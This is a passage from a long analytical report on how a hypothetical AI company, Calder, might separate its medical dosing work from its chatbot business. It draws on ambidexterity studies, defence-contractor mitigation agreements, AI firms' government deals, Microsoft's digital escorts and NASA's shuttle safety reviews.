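The contact-lens maker Ciba Vision set up separate units for new products and manufacturing methods, one of them in Germany. All the project leaders reported to one vice president, who knew the old business well. The president paid for the projects by cancelling dozens of smaller ones on conventional lenses, and sales rose from about $300 million to more than $1 billion in ten years. He was willing to take money from the established business because he expected it to decline, a reason Calder's chief executive doesn't have, since its chatbot business is growing.

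### How far selection could explain the result

The gap in results between the designs is too large to be due to chance, but the companies chose their own designs. A chief executive who believed in a project may have been more likely both to give it a separate unit and to help it in other ways.

If the design made no difference and only the chief executive's backing mattered, with 95% of backed projects succeeding and 5% of those without it, roughly 98% of the ambidextrous projects would need to have had backing to produce 14 successes out of 15. Only about 6% of the projects with other designs could have had it, since about two out of 20 succeeded.

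The definitions of the designs make such a clean split more believable. By definition, an ambidextrous project sits under senior management and an unsupported team does not, so the comparison partly shows that projects do better when powerful people are responsible for them. This explains less about the functional projects, which also sat within the regular management. Selection probably explains much of the gap, but not all of it.

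Two other features of the study should lower confidence in the exact percentages. The 35 attempts came from only 15 business units, so many of them shared managers and markets. "Practical learning" is a flexible standard, and a judge might apply it more generously to a project known to have its own unit.

Some projects changed design partway through, which allows a comparison within the same company. Eight moved to the ambidextrous design, and seven of them improved substantially. Three moved away from it, and two of those got substantially worse. This is better evidence than the overall success rates, but managers tend to reorganise projects that are going badly, and some of those would have recovered anyway. Managers also change other things at the same time. Curley, for example, replaced the head of the online service, let several senior executives go and rewrote the bonus scheme, so nobody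 can tell how much of the improvement came from the new structure.

Later research that followed 13 business units and 22 innovations over time found the same pattern. The ambidextrous design outperformed functional designs, cross-functional teams and spin-outs. Results also improved in projects that switched to it and declined in those that dropped it. But the sample was even smaller, and companies again chose their own designs.

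### Whether separation works by itself

Jansen, Tempelaar and colleagues (2009), in *Structural Differentiation and Ambidexterity*, tested the idea on a larger and more ordinary group of companies. They sent a questionnaire to the heads of 4,000 randomly chosen firms, asking how far the firm separated its units and how it connected them. A year later they asked those who had replied how much the firm innovated, both for new markets and for existing customers, and added the two scores to measure ambidexterity. 230 firms answered both questionnaires.

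Firms that separated their units more were also more ambidextrous. Firms one standard deviation higher in separation, a typical difference between firms, were on average 0.23 standard deviations higher in ambidexterity. When Jansen and colleagues accounted for four kinds of link between the units, the figure fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant.

The first column below shows the association between separation and each link, and the second shows the association between that link and ambidexterity. Their product is the part of the original 0.23 that the link accounts for.

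| Link | Separation and the link | The link and ambidexterity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior team that gets on well | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Cross-unit teams, liaison staff and job rotation | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Senior bonuses tied to the whole firm's results | 0.30 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.02 |
| Informal contact among employees | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The products add up to about 0.12, half the total. Jansen and colleagues conclude that separation works indirectly, through the senior team and the cross-unit teams. They may be right, but the remaining 0.11 is about as large as the effect through all four links together, and a survey of 230 firms could easily miss a real effect of that size. It is safer to conclude that separation helps more when the company also builds links, and that its benefit without them is uncertain.

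The survey has other weaknesses. Most of the answers came from one executive in each firm, though in some firms colleagues also answered and largely agreed. It also measured separation and links between units at the same time, so firms with good liaison staff may have felt safer about separating their units.

Curley tied his executives' bonuses to growth across print, web and television, and Ciba Vision rewarded managers mainly for the whole company's performance. Jansen and colleagues found no significant benefit from shared incentives like these. Calder could therefore leave the head of the dosing unit out of any bonus that depends on chatbot growth, and would probably lose little coordination.

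### Results across many studies

Fourne, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2019), in *Structural and Contextual Approaches to Ambidexterity*, pooled 114 studies covering 33,492 organisations and found that separation helped firms of all sizes balance exploration and exploitation, especially in high-technology industries. But service firms did better without it. Calder is a high-technology company that would be selling the hospital something close to a service, so these findings could support either design.

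*Organizational Ambidexterity and Performance* (Junni and colleagues, 2013) combined earlier studies to find out whether being ambidextrous makes a company more successful. The overall correlation was only 0.06 after statistical correction, according to *Learning Organizational Ambidexterity* (Kerry and DeSimone, 2019). A correlation of that size accounts for less than 0.5% of the differences in performance between companies. If the measures follow a bell curve, about 52% of companies with above-average ambidexterity would also have above-average performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

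Junni and colleagues found stronger effects outside manufacturing, and in studies that relied on people's impressions of performance or collected all their data at one time. The last two patterns are a reason for caution about findings across the field. A director whose company has had a good year may rate both its innovation and its results highly, and in survey data that optimism would look like a benefit of ambidexterity.

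Kerry and DeSimone think poor measurement has hidden a larger benefit. Researchers usually score exploration and exploitation separately and then add, subtract or multiply the scores, although in theory each kind of work supports the other. In 50 studies, they found that the two explained more jointly than either did alone. Marin Idarraga, Hurtado González and colleagues (2025) found less encouraging results in 330 studies, and dispute that ambidexterity affects performance directly.

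Separation could still be useful, since a company may need two kinds of work whether or not combining them raises its profits. But the success rate was 90% in 15 chosen cases, while the correlation across the field was only 0.06, which is a good reason not to promise Calder's directors dramatic results.

### A simulation of isolated groups

The companies in these studies differ in so many ways that researchers can't easily isolate the effect of contact between units. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006) used a computer model in which they could change the amount of contact and keep everything else the same.

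The model is an extension of one by March, in which employees learn from the company's official beliefs while the company learns from its best-informed employees. March found that the company ended up knowing most when employees were slow to adopt its beliefs, because their disagreements gave it something to learn from. Fang and colleagues removed the official beliefs and let people learn directly from each other:

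1. The world consists of 100 facts, each of which is either 1 or −1. Everyone starts with a random belief about each fact, which can be 1, −1 or 0 for no opinion. On average, a third of a person's beliefs are right.
2. Beliefs count in blocks of five. A block earns five points if all five beliefs are right and nothing if even one is wrong. The maximum score is 100, but a random starter has only a 1 in 243 chance of getting any one block right, so the average score at the start is about 0.4.
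3. People belong to groups of seven, and each person has links to the other six.
4. The linking parameter, β, sets how isolated the groups are. The computer goes through the links and, with probability β, reconnects each one to a random person elsewhere. At β = 0 the groups stay nearly isolated. At β = 0.1 about a tenth of the links cross between groups, or roughly two of the 21 links in each group. At β = 1 the groups disappear into a random network.
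5. In each round, everyone looks at the people they have links to and picks out those with higher scores. For each fact, they find the majority view among those people and adopt it with a probability of 30%. Someone with no better-scoring contact changes nothing.
6. The rounds continue until nobody's beliefs change.

Fang and colleagues ran each setting 100 times. The organisation ended with the highest average score when β was around 0.1, and the score fell as β rose from there to 1. Nearly isolated groups learned slowly and did poorly. The average score stayed close to zero when groups had no contact with each other, and reached only about 36.7 when everyone was linked to everyone else.

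Copying spreads good beliefs but also destroys differences. Imagine that one group at Calder understands unit conversion but is wrong about kidney function, while another is right about kidney function but wrong about unit conversion. If everybody watches everybody, people copy whoever scores highest overall at the start. If that is the first group, its mistakes about kidney function can replace the second group's correct beliefs before anyone has combined what both groups know. If the groups never meet, both kinds of knowledge survive but nobody has both. With a few links between the groups, each has time to work something out before its ideas spread.

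*Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* is a fuller version, published in 2010. Moderate linking still did best when the difficulty of the problem was varied, the world changed and some of the staff were replaced.

Calder could not use the 10% figure directly. The model has many small groups of equal size, while Calder has 800 people on one side and 40 on the other. People in the model also always know which of their contacts is doing better. In a hospital business, the team with the fewest recorded errors may be the one that doesn't report them, and its colleagues would then copy the wrong team. The model does support the claim that a unit can be too isolated to learn, or too connected to keep its own ideas. But nobody in it has a deadline or a manager, so it can't show whether a boundary would protect the dosing engineers from pressure to launch.

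### When the careful work needs protection

Calder would use a separate unit to protect careful work rather than a new venture, and some of the findings apply to that purpose better than others.

March's explanation of why some work loses out applies well to high-assurance work, because it depends on how quickly and clearly results appear, not on whether the work is new. The chatbot team can see within days whether a feature attracts users. By contrast, a dosing tool that proposes a dangerous dose once in 10,000 uses would do so about 1.8 times a year at a hospital that uses it 50 times a day. If the engineers halve the failure rate, the hospital still has a 60% chance of at least one dangerous dose in the following year, and it would have had a 16% chance of none without the improvement. A manager who judged the engineers by the year's incidents could easily reward the wrong team. The benefit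 also goes mostly to patients, who are far removed from Calder's promotion decisions.

The finding that isolated units do badly also holds, at least when they are cut off from knowledge they need. The dosing unit would need to know about the base model's faults, much as USAToday.com needed the newspaper's stories. The four unsupported teams, the Jansen survey and the simulation all support this finding, although each is weak evidence alone. Liaison staff and temporary joint teams look like the best links, since they pass on information without giving the chatbot's managers any say over the dosing engineers' pay.

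A close-knit senior team is a more doubtful benefit. Jansen and colleagues measured closeness partly by asking whether senior managers "are quick to defend each other from criticism by outsiders". Such closeness may help a company launch new products. But in a company that sells dosing tools, the critic could be a hospital pharmacist who has noticed a pattern of overdoses, and it would be dangerous for senior managers to defend each other against that criticism.

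Another advantage of a separate unit, according to O'Reilly and Tushman, is that it shields the established business from the distraction of launching something new. At Calder, that distraction would be thinking about patients, which the chatbot team also needs to do.

The success rates are the findings that apply least well to high-assurance work. A company should be pleased if 14 of its 15 ventures succeed, because it loses only money on the failure and profits from the others cover the loss. But if a hospital group bought 15 dosing tools and one was lethal, the 14 good ones would not make up for it. An organizational design that improves average results could also make the worst results worse, and these studies might not reveal it.

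### A study that could settle it

A convincing study would have to assign companies to designs at random instead of letting them choose. AI companies are unlikely to volunteer for this, but a large buyer could make it a condition of sale. A national health service, for example, could draw lots among the suppliers of dosing tools. One group would put its dosing staff in a separate unit with liaison staff and seats on the senior team. Another would keep them within its product teams. Every supplier would have to spend the same share of its budget on safety. Otherwise, the separate units might do better only because they had more money.

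The main outcome would be the rate of dangerous doses on a large set of hidden test cases. The researchers should also record how long news of a fault in the base model took to reach the dosing staff, and how often the staff's objections delayed a launch. They would test each supplier's consumer chatbot with questions about medication to check for harm on the consumer side.

The number of suppliers depends on how much their products differ to begin with. Assume that the natural logarithm of the failure rate has a standard deviation of 1, which means that a typical product is within a factor of about 2.7 of the middle one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that separation halves the rate, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

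n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 2)² ≈ 33

suppliers. That makes 66 for two designs, or 99 if the health service also wanted to test independent reviewers. There may not be that many suppliers with comparable products, especially if most of them license a base model from the same few companies. A smaller study could compare how many planted faults each design catches. The full version would need to continue through at least one bad year for sales, when a chief executive would be most tempted to cut the dosing staff's testing time.

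## Defence and government divisions of technology companies

Without such a trial, some of the closest evidence comes from defence, where governments have bought from separate company divisions since the Second World War. Some of these divisions design and build what they supply, while others mainly sell and support what the rest of the company makes. A hospital unit at Calder would raise the standard of the dosing tool only if it had some control over how the tool and the model inside it are built.

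### Lockheed's Skunk Works

The best-known separate division in the defence industry began in 1943, when the US Army wanted a jet fighter quickly. Kelly Johnson, an engineer at the aircraft maker Lockheed, took a small team away from the main factory, and they built the P-80 prototype in 143 days. The team, nicknamed the Skunk Works, grew into a permanent division that built the U-2 and SR-71 spy planes and the F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service.

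Lockheed separated the Skunk Works for speed and secrecy, and Johnson's fourteen rules for running it reflect those aims. They require a manager with almost complete control of the programme, who reports to a division president or above, and a staff of 10% to 25% of the usual size. They also require that drawings be easy to change, that inspectors avoid repeating each other's checks, and that the company flight-test its own aircraft. Calder's dosing engineers would welcome the rule about control. But the rules on inspection and testing leave much of the assessment to the people who built the aircraft, while IEC 61508 requires an independent organisation to assess the most critical systems.

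In October 1944 Lockheed's chief test pilot, Milo Burcham, died when the main fuel pump of an early P-80 failed. The aircraft had a newly fitted emergency pump, but nobody had briefed him on it. Test flying was dangerous everywhere in 1944, so one death is weak evidence about Johnson's methods. It does illustrate that when a design changes quickly, someone who needs to know about a change may not hear of it.

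The Skunk Works controlled the standard of what it supplied because it designed and built whole aircraft. Johnson could change a faulty part without asking the managers of Lockheed's airliner business. Calder's hospital unit could likewise change the dosing screen itself, but not a base model that the chatbot division trains.

### The rules for foreign-owned contractors

A foreign-owned company made flight controls for the F-117, according to *Defense Industrial Security* (1996), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO. The Pentagon allows foreign-owned companies to do such work if they accept a legal arrangement that insulates them from their owners. These arrangements are among the strictest boundaries any government imposes between a company and its parent.

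Two arrangements are common when foreigners own most of a company. Under a special security agreement, the owner has some say in running the business but may not see classified information. Under a proxy agreement, the owner keeps the shares but gives the voting rights to American citizens whom the government has approved. A voting trust is almost the same, except that the owner also transfers legal title to the shares. The table is based on *Mitigation Agreements*, a guide from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees these companies.

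| | Special security agreement | Proxy agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the board | Three outside directors, one or two company officers with security clearances, and one or two directors who represent the owner | Three proxy holders and any other directors they elect |
| What the owner may decide | Ordinary business matters, while the outside directors watch | Only whether to sell major assets, pledge the shares, merge, dissolve the company or file for bankruptcy |
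| What the owner may not see | Classified and export-controlled information, without authorisation | The same |
| Limits on secret work | The most sensitive contracts may need a finding that access will not harm national security | None beyond those for any cleared company |
| How long it lasts | Five years | Five years |

The outside directors and proxy holders must live in the United States, hold a security clearance and have had no previous involvement with the company or its owner. The owner nominates them, but the government has to approve them.

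Under a special security agreement, the other board members can sometimes outvote the outside directors, such as when three outside directors sit with two officers and two directors who represent the owner. Secrets go to a separate government security committee, which excludes the owner's representatives. The outside directors outnumber the officers on that committee by at least three to two.

The current federal rules, published online in the eCFR, also cover daily work. The company must map which computer networks it shares with its owner and which it protects. It generally can't have offices at the same address as its owner, and it needs approval for services that either provides to the other. Managers choose the company's security officer, but they need the agreement of the head of the security committee to appoint or replace that person.

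The government meets the committee at least once a year. The committee's head must also submit an annual report that describes every breach, including accidental ones, and any change in senior managers, structure or ownership.

Calder could copy the proxy agreement by treating its own chatbot business as the foreign owner. Its chief executive could then sell or close the hospital subsidiary, but could not bring forward a launch or replace a reviewer. This boundary would be much stronger than an ordinary subsidiary's. But the base model would count as a service from the owner, which the rules permit with approval, so the subsidiary could still inherit the model's faults.

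The agreements also differ from a safety case in that they are meant to protect secrets and stop the owner from disrupting classified contracts. A company could obey every clause and still make a bad flight control, which the military customer would have to discover through its own specifications and tests.

### How well the agreements work

GAO examined 14 of these companies in the early 1990s and looked at whether the people who were supposed to enforce the agreements were doing so. It chose the companies by judgement, so they may not represent the others, and it did not try to find out whether any secrets had leaked.

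Most outside directors and proxy holders were doing little. They earned between $1,500 and $75,000 a year, usually for attending four meetings. They seemed actively involved in both management and security at only two companies. At one proxy company, the board had not met in person for four years. When officials suggested closer monitoring at two companies, some directors flatly refused, saying such detailed work was not their role.

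Owners also had influence that voting rules did not remove. One foreign parent rejected its proxy company's strategic plan and said it would keep objecting until the plan included more collaboration with the parent. Another had lent its proxy company more than the company was worth, and a proxy holder thought the business would probably have failed without the loans. Directors of a company that depends on its parent's loans have a strong reason not to offend the parent, even if they are free to vote as they like.

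One proxy holder was also the company's part-time chief executive. He received about $272,000 a year for the two roles, compared with a $50,000 stipend for a proxy holder alone. Calder would have the same problem if a reviewer who reported to the board was paid mostly by the launch executive.

Ordinary business brought companies into frequent contact with their owners. At one company with a special security agreement, the owner's representatives made 236 visits in a year, lasting about a week on average, so four or five visitors were on site on a typical day. Their work was often legitimate, but the engineers they met knew the secrets. Reports of these meetings usually listed the attendees and the name of the programme, but not what they discussed.

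In at least one case, the structure worked as intended. A security officer wanted a new control, but the company's president overruled him. The officer complained to the outside directors, who imposed the control and let the managers believe they had thought of it themselves. The officer needed outsiders who had authority over the president and whom he could trust not to expose him. Similarly, a 1993 government survey found that the most successful directors checked compliance independently rather than relying on the company's managers.

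The government was not checking very thoroughly either. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2005) found that the agency then in charge did not know how many contractors were under protective measures, or how well they complied overall. The agency relied on companies to report their own foreign dealings. The Pentagon rejected GAO's recommendations and said the process was adequate, but offered no evidence.

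The agency's checks later improved. By 2014 it was overseeing more than 350 companies under these agreements and comparing their reports with commercial databases, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Assessment of DoD Processes in Support of Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014). In fiscal year 2012 it reviewed the forms of more than 1,500 companies, and its better checks found that about 9% of those applying for clearance had foreign ties they had not reported. That figure suggests how much the agency could have missed when it trusted the forms.

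GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) covers all cleared contractors, including American-owned ones. In fiscal year 2025 the agency carried out more than 4,600 security reviews and recorded 815 violations. It oversees more than 12,500 facilities, so reviewing each one once would take about two years and eight months at that rate. These figures can't be used to compare foreign-owned companies with others.

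Directors who want to enforce an agreement may have more protection now than in the 1990s, when most special security agreements let the owner replace any director for any reason. In *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*, the lawyers Brower and Capito (2025) warn companies that a problematic outside director is hard to remove and may complain to the government about improper control. Because outside directors are hard to remove, they can act independently of the owner.

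Calder's hospital subsidiary would lack that kind of support unless a regulator or the hospital provided it. The Pentagon can suspend a company's clearance, and the company cannot win new classified contracts until it gets the clearance back. If Calder's own directors created the boundary, breaching it would carry no comparable penalty, and they could abolish it at their next meeting.

### Google Public Sector

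Google had no foreign owner to keep out, but it still created a separate subsidiary for American public-sector customers. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, announced in *Introducing Google Public Sector* (Kurian, 2022) that it would serve federal, state and local governments, schools and universities. It would have its own board, and Karen Dahut became its first permanent chief executive later that year.

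Kurian's reasons for a separate division were mostly practical. Some government programmes require staff with security clearances and secure buildings for them to work in, and he said in Defense One's *New Google Division Will Take Aim at Pentagon Battle-Network Contracts* that the division would let Google add both more quickly. It would start with about 500 people. A Google insider said it could develop its own strategy for acquisitions, security certification and spending.

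These are real powers, and control over security certification could affect the quality of the service. But the subsidiary's main job was to bring Google Cloud's existing products to the government. Kurian called its board a "feedback channel" that would help ensure the products met customers' needs. He did not mention any power to reject the parent's products, the power an outside reviewer at Calder would need most. The subsidiary would also follow Google's existing principles.

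Google had adopted those principles after employees forced it to give up Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles still left the military considerable room. A spokesperson told Defense One that they applied to custom AI work, not to general use of the company's cloud. In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons, which changed the rules its subsidiary had inherited.

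In March 2026 Google began to supply AI agents based on its Gemini models to the Pentagon's three million staff. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026), the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, said the agents would start on unclassified networks "because that's where most of the users are". Starting where most of the users are is a sensible way to introduce office software. A safety engineer might also start with the less dangerous work, but would want evidence from it before moving to more dangerous work.

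Classified use followed in April, when Google amended an existing $200 million contract to let the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) describes three of the reported terms:

- Both sides agree that the system should not carry out domestic mass surveillance or run autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.
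- Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

More than 600 employees, many from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, signed a letter against the deal. They addressed it to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rather than DeepMind's head. This is only indirect evidence that Google's leadership, rather than DeepMind's, made the decision, since the employees may have appealed to the most powerful person. Other evidence also suggests this. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Alex Turner, a DeepMind scientist, says he spent two months trying to prevent the deal. Google's leadership defended it in a memo to staff.

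Google Public Sector also depends on its parent company to carry out the clause on filters. It can receive a request to loosen a filter, but most of the people who understand how the change would affect Gemini work outside the division. If customers later found that the model misread intercepted messages, the division would probably have to ask the same people to fix it.

Another DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google was offering general-purpose models that it had not specifically trained or evaluated for purposes such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. If that is right, Google had set up a separate subsidiary without setting a separate standard of evidence for its models. The subsidiary's cleared staff and secure buildings control who may handle a model, but they don't address the researcher's complaint, which is about whether the model is good enough for the job.

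### OpenAI's and Anthropic's government models

Compared with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have done less to separate government work within the company but, in some respects, more to provide separate models for it. In June 2025 OpenAI combined its existing public-sector work in a programme called OpenAI for Government, which offered government versions of ChatGPT and, on a limited basis, custom models for national security. In the same month Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies that work with classified information. It said these models would refuse less often when given classified material and had gone through the same safety testing as its other models.

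| Company | What is separate | What is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A subsidiary with its own board, cleared staff and secure facilities | Gemini, the researchers who train it and the parent's AI principles |
| OpenAI | A government programme, cleared staff, government cloud systems, some custom models and contract terms | Base models, most research staff and top management |
| Anthropic | Claude Gov models, classified networks and some terms of use | The technology behind Claude, safety testing and top management |

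A separate version helps if the developer adapts it to the customer's work and tests it on that work. Claude Gov's lower refusal rate probably makes it more useful to an intelligence analyst, who has good reason to ask about weapons. But refusing less often doesn't make its answers more accurate, and tests that suit an ordinary model may miss errors that matter in intelligence work. Khlaaf and colleagues' concern that faults can survive later training also applies to these versions, because they come from commercial models.

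OpenAI has also put people with military experience near the top of the company. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined its board in 2024. In November 2026, according to *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026), it hired Dan Driscoll, who had been US Army Secretary until September. Driscoll will advise OpenAI's partners on using AI to modernise national security policy and strategy. He may help them use the models responsibly, but his job, as OpenAI describes it, is not to decide whether a model is ready.

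In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over who sets the limits on such models. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly defended the refusal. The Pentagon then told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". In May 2026 Anthropic was still challenging the label in court.

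So the company's leadership set the limits, and the penalty affected much more than the government models. A defence contractor that used an ordinary version of Claude to write software would also have to stop using it. If a hospital unit at Calder refused a large customer's terms, the chatbot business could likewise lose sales, and its managers would have a reason to press the unit to accept them.

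At OpenAI, too, the chief executive handled the matter. The company accepted the "all lawful" wording, although it had publicly supported Anthropic's limits. After employees and customers protested, Sam Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance. It also appeared to lack Google's clause about adjusting filters. He warned that other parts of the contract might weaken these protections.

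These arguments were all about what the military may do with a model, not how often the model may be wrong. A buyer could win every argument about lawful use and still receive a system that nobody had tested for choosing targets. A hospital faces less conflict over permitted uses, since it and Calder both want correct doses, but it would have to write the acceptable failure rate into the contract.

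### Microsoft's digital escorts

A government division can have its own network, cleared staff and approved security plan, and still depend on the rest of the company to keep its systems running. In July 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that for nearly a decade Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. The systems held some of the most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supported military operations.

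The Pentagon required anyone handling this data to be an American citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft's engineers worked all over the world, so it hired Americans with security clearances, whom it called "digital escorts", to stand between them and the Pentagon. A repair went like this:

1. Something goes wrong in a Microsoft product that the Pentagon uses.
2. An engineer in China takes on the job through an online ticket.
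3. An escort in the United States picks up the ticket and meets the engineer on a video call.
4. The engineer sends the escort a set of computer commands.
5. The escort enters them into the Pentagon's system.

Many escorts could not tell what the commands would do. One staffing company advertised the job starting at $18 an hour, or about $37,000 a year full-time. The job mainly required a clearance, and technical skills were only "highly preferred" or "nice to have". Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort would have "no idea" if a script with an innocent name did something malicious.

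The Pentagon had asked whether Microsoft could hire US citizens to maintain its cloud. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with federal officials, told ProPublica that labour costs would have made the service prohibitively expensive. He called escorts "the path of least resistance". Another former manager, Pradeep Nair, said that using escorts let the company get to market faster. A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy said they had warned that the idea was too risky, but that Crowley and a senior executive had dismissed the concern. Crowley did not recall the discussion.

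Microsoft said it had other safeguards, including that the foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' systems or data, that escorts were trained, and that an employee in the United States reviewed requests. Nair also pointed to logs that could reveal problems and thought the remaining risk was minimal. ProPublica did not establish that any engineer had used the arrangement to attack the government. But logs often help only after the damage is done, and Erickson himself described the escort as providing "a recording and a witness", not as someone who could prevent harm.

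The outside checks also missed the problem. Microsoft's 125-page security plan from 2025 said that escorts would accompany staff who had not passed screening, but ProPublica found that it never mentioned foreign engineers. The Pentagon's IT agency accepted the plan. Microsoft had hired and paid Kratos, the outside firm that assessed it, as the government's process allows. A former official compared this to a restaurant choosing its own health inspector, while Kratos strongly denied that clients could buy a result.

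Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Pentagon systems that July, soon after the arrangement became public. ProPublica reported that in August the Pentagon sent the company a formal letter of concern, ordered an outside audit and began to investigate whether the engineers had put anything harmful in the code. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Microsoft had designed the programme "to comply with contracting rules". The programme satisfied the rule's wording but gave up much of the protection the rule was meant to provide.

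According to ProPublica, new rules in September barred staff from adversarial countries from working on the Pentagon's cloud, required escorts to understand the technology they supervise, and made companies log each command along with the names and countries of the people involved. In December, Congress's annual defence law barred people based in China and other adversarial countries from these systems (Dudley and Burke, 2025, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*). The September rules still let engineers from other foreign countries work with an escort. The requirement for qualified escorts may therefore matter more than the ban, because it is the only change that gives escorts a chance of recognising a bad command.

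Calder could end up with its own digital escorts. Suppose the hospital system runs on separate machines that only the hospital unit's staff may touch, and one night the dosing tool stops working. The engineers who understand the base model all work on the chatbot. They send a repair to the unit's technician, who pastes it in without understanding it because forty wards are waiting. This breaks no rule. To prevent it, the unit would need its own engineers who can understand the repair, a tested older version to run while they check it, and permission to leave the repaired version switched off until morning.

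## Safety reviewers at NASA and Boeing

Many of Microsoft's escorts could not have recognised a dangerous command. NASA's and Boeing's reviewers understood rockets and aircraft, but they shared a budget and a schedule with the people they reviewed, as Calder's internal reviewers would. After four fatal flights, investigators examined how that had affected the reviewers' work.

### NASA before Challenger

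The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people on board died. Rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold and let hot gas escape from one of the booster rockets. Engineers had been finding damaged O-rings after flights for years.

NASA had safety staff at its headquarters and main centres, and an outside watchdog, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. In 1990 the sociologist Diane Vaughan published a study of why none of these regulators had intervened. She traced their failure to distance, which limited the information they received, and to their dependence on NASA's resources, which weakened their power to act.

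In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) uses the term "structural secrecy" for the effect of distance. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and the team responsible for each component judged its risk and defended that judgement in a series of meetings called the Flight Readiness Review. Outsiders at these meetings questioned the teams aggressively but had to rely on the teams' own data. When the booster team produced calculations showing that the O-ring damage was tolerable, senior managers and safety officials accepted them.

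Information can get lost without anyone hiding it. Until 1983, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, project offices had to report all problems with flight-critical hardware to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston. The director of safety at Johnson Space Center then submitted a change to streamline the system, which ended most of those reports. In 1984 and 1985 Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, did not send the Houston managers any of its monthly problem reports.

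NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for their funding and their place in its hierarchy. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that NASA could cut these staff when it needed to save money, and that they had no means of running tests that might contradict the engineers. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware.

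The outside panel was more independent, but it inspected infrequently and generally heard of a problem only if NASA's engineers already considered it serious. So NASA had dependent reviewers close to the work and independent ones far from it. In the reviewer's-choice model described earlier, distance lowers a reviewer's estimate of the danger, and a dependent reviewer has more to lose by blocking a release.

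Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, told the commission that anyone who had assembled the O-ring data properly would have seen a trend that "just jumps off the page at you". The type of joint that failed had an O-ring problem on one of the first nine flights and on more than half of the next sixteen, including Challenger's last. But the trend is clearer in hindsight. A reviewer on the eve of the launch would have had 24 flights to examine, at least nine of them with damage. If nine damaged flights had fallen at random among the 24, there would have been about a 5% chance of finding no more than one in the first nine. Such a pattern is a good reason to demand more tests, but it might not have persuaded engineers who had an explanation for each incident.

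The commission blamed particular managers, some of whom it thought had broken rules about reporting problems upward. Vaughan concluded from NASA's documents that the managers had followed the rules. Each time a damaged seal came back, the team investigated, found a local cause and widened the range of damage it considered normal. She calls this the normalization of deviance. A company can replace managers who break rules, but if Vaughan is right, new managers in the same structure may make the same mistakes. NASA transferred some of the managers responsible and others retired early, and 17 years later the agency lost another shuttle.

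### From Challenger to Columbia

The commission wanted a safety office independent of NASA's programmes, with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office that year and hired George Rodney, from the aerospace company Martin Marietta, to run it. He reported directly to the head of NASA, which is about as strong a reporting line as an internal reviewer can have.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the new office never received direct authority over safety work at NASA's centres. The centres' safety offices still got their funding from the programmes they oversaw. Congress's auditors had objected to this in 1990, but NASA never centralised the funding. In 2002 a task force proposed requiring three "keys" for every launch, with an independent safety group holding one of them.

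Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during launch. Foam had been striking shuttles for 22 years, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

Engineers assessing the debris strike on Columbia asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The board thought NASA had reversed the burden of proof, since managers should have had to show that the shuttle was safe. The engineers also relied on a computer model designed for debris about 400 times smaller than the piece that hit the shuttle, and safety staff did not challenge this. A 40-minute briefing on the analysis had shrunk to a three-minute item by the time it reached the managers running the mission.

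The board found that programmes "bought" safety services from the centres, so a programme's budget affected how much checking it received. One division chief at Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety, and had to independently assess his own activities. In meetings, the people safety staff might have opposed almost always had more information and more analysts than they did. If Calder's launch executive bought reviewers' hours from a central safety office, he could shorten a review by buying fewer hours, and the office would have a reason to keep him happy.

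The programme also had too much control over its own safety waivers. NASA was tracking 4,222 hazards that could destroy a shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than 36% of those waivers, or over 1,160, had gone ten years without review, so NASA was still accepting potentially fatal risks on old evidence.

### What NASA did next

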